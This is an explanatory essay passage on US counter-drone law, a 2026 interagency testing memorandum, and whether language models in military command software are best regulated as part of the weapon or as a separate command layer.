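US federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and makes it a crime to destroy one, and jamming its radio signals is generally illegal too. Congress has made exceptions for the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, covering particular missions and protected places. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended the power to state and local officers who have the required training and approved equipment. *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal agencies took steps in July 2026 to get them that technology faster. The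 owner of a stadium or a power station still has no general right to bring down a drone, even one that looks dangerous.

In November 2026 the four departments signed a memorandum with the Department of Transportation on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. Vincent reported that a White House task force had led the work and that the agencies didn't publish the text. According to their press release, the Federal Aviation Administration will quickly assess the safety of each proposed system and may close airspace if it sees a danger. This check is important because jammers can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing airliners. The agreement can't give any department a power that Congress has withheld, and nothing in the release suggests that it tries to.

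The review has a precedent on the Mexican border, where the FAA watched demonstrations of a counter-drone system and concluded that it did not increase the risk to airline passengers.

Shared software makes these legal limits easier to overlook. Soldiers, federal agents and police officers might all see a drone on the same Lattice picture of the airspace, but have different legal powers to stop it. Before a language model acted on the order "take it down", the system would need to check who gave it, where the drone is and what powers that person has there. It would be safer to make this check outside the model, where DroneServer enforces its geofence, using fixed permissions tied to each user's account.

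### The weapon or the command layer?

The doubts above arise mostly because existing rules apply weapon by weapon, while a language model in command software may serve a dozen weapons or none.

There are good reasons to keep regulating the weapon as a whole. A mistranslated order is deadly because the weapon carries explosives. A rule on command software in general would also apply to ports, wind farms and rescue teams, and it would need constant revision as the software changed. Testing the complete weapon can expose mistakes that testing the model alone would miss, such as a correct coordinate sent to the wrong drone. Governments also don't have to decide which of the weapon's programs is the "AI".

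CSIS, by contrast, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike has become a weapon system in its own right, and that regulation and military doctrine should treat it as one. A fault in this software can affect every drone connected to it, yet separate reviews of each drone could all miss the fault. The software also changes more often than the drones. If a new interceptor can join a network in hours, its reviewers may never have tested it with the model that will give it orders.

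A rule for the command layer could require a separate channel for weapon release, logs written by ordinary software, a list of the effectors each model can reach, and new tests whenever someone replaces the model. Inspectors and accident investigators could also use these records. But a military could avoid a rule that covered only central software by moving target selection onto the drones. Extending the rule to every planning tool would impose excessive testing on harmless staff work.

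The better solution is probably to keep approving weapons as a whole but to count more software as part of the weapon. If a program's output can change which object gets hit without a person checking that object, reviewers should test the program as part of the weapon, wherever it runs. This would include the model that divides the valley among six drones and the one that works out which truck is "second from the bridge", but not a model that writes the morning summary. A tool that proposes targets would remain the hard case, since it can be left out only if the officer who approves its suggestions really checks them.
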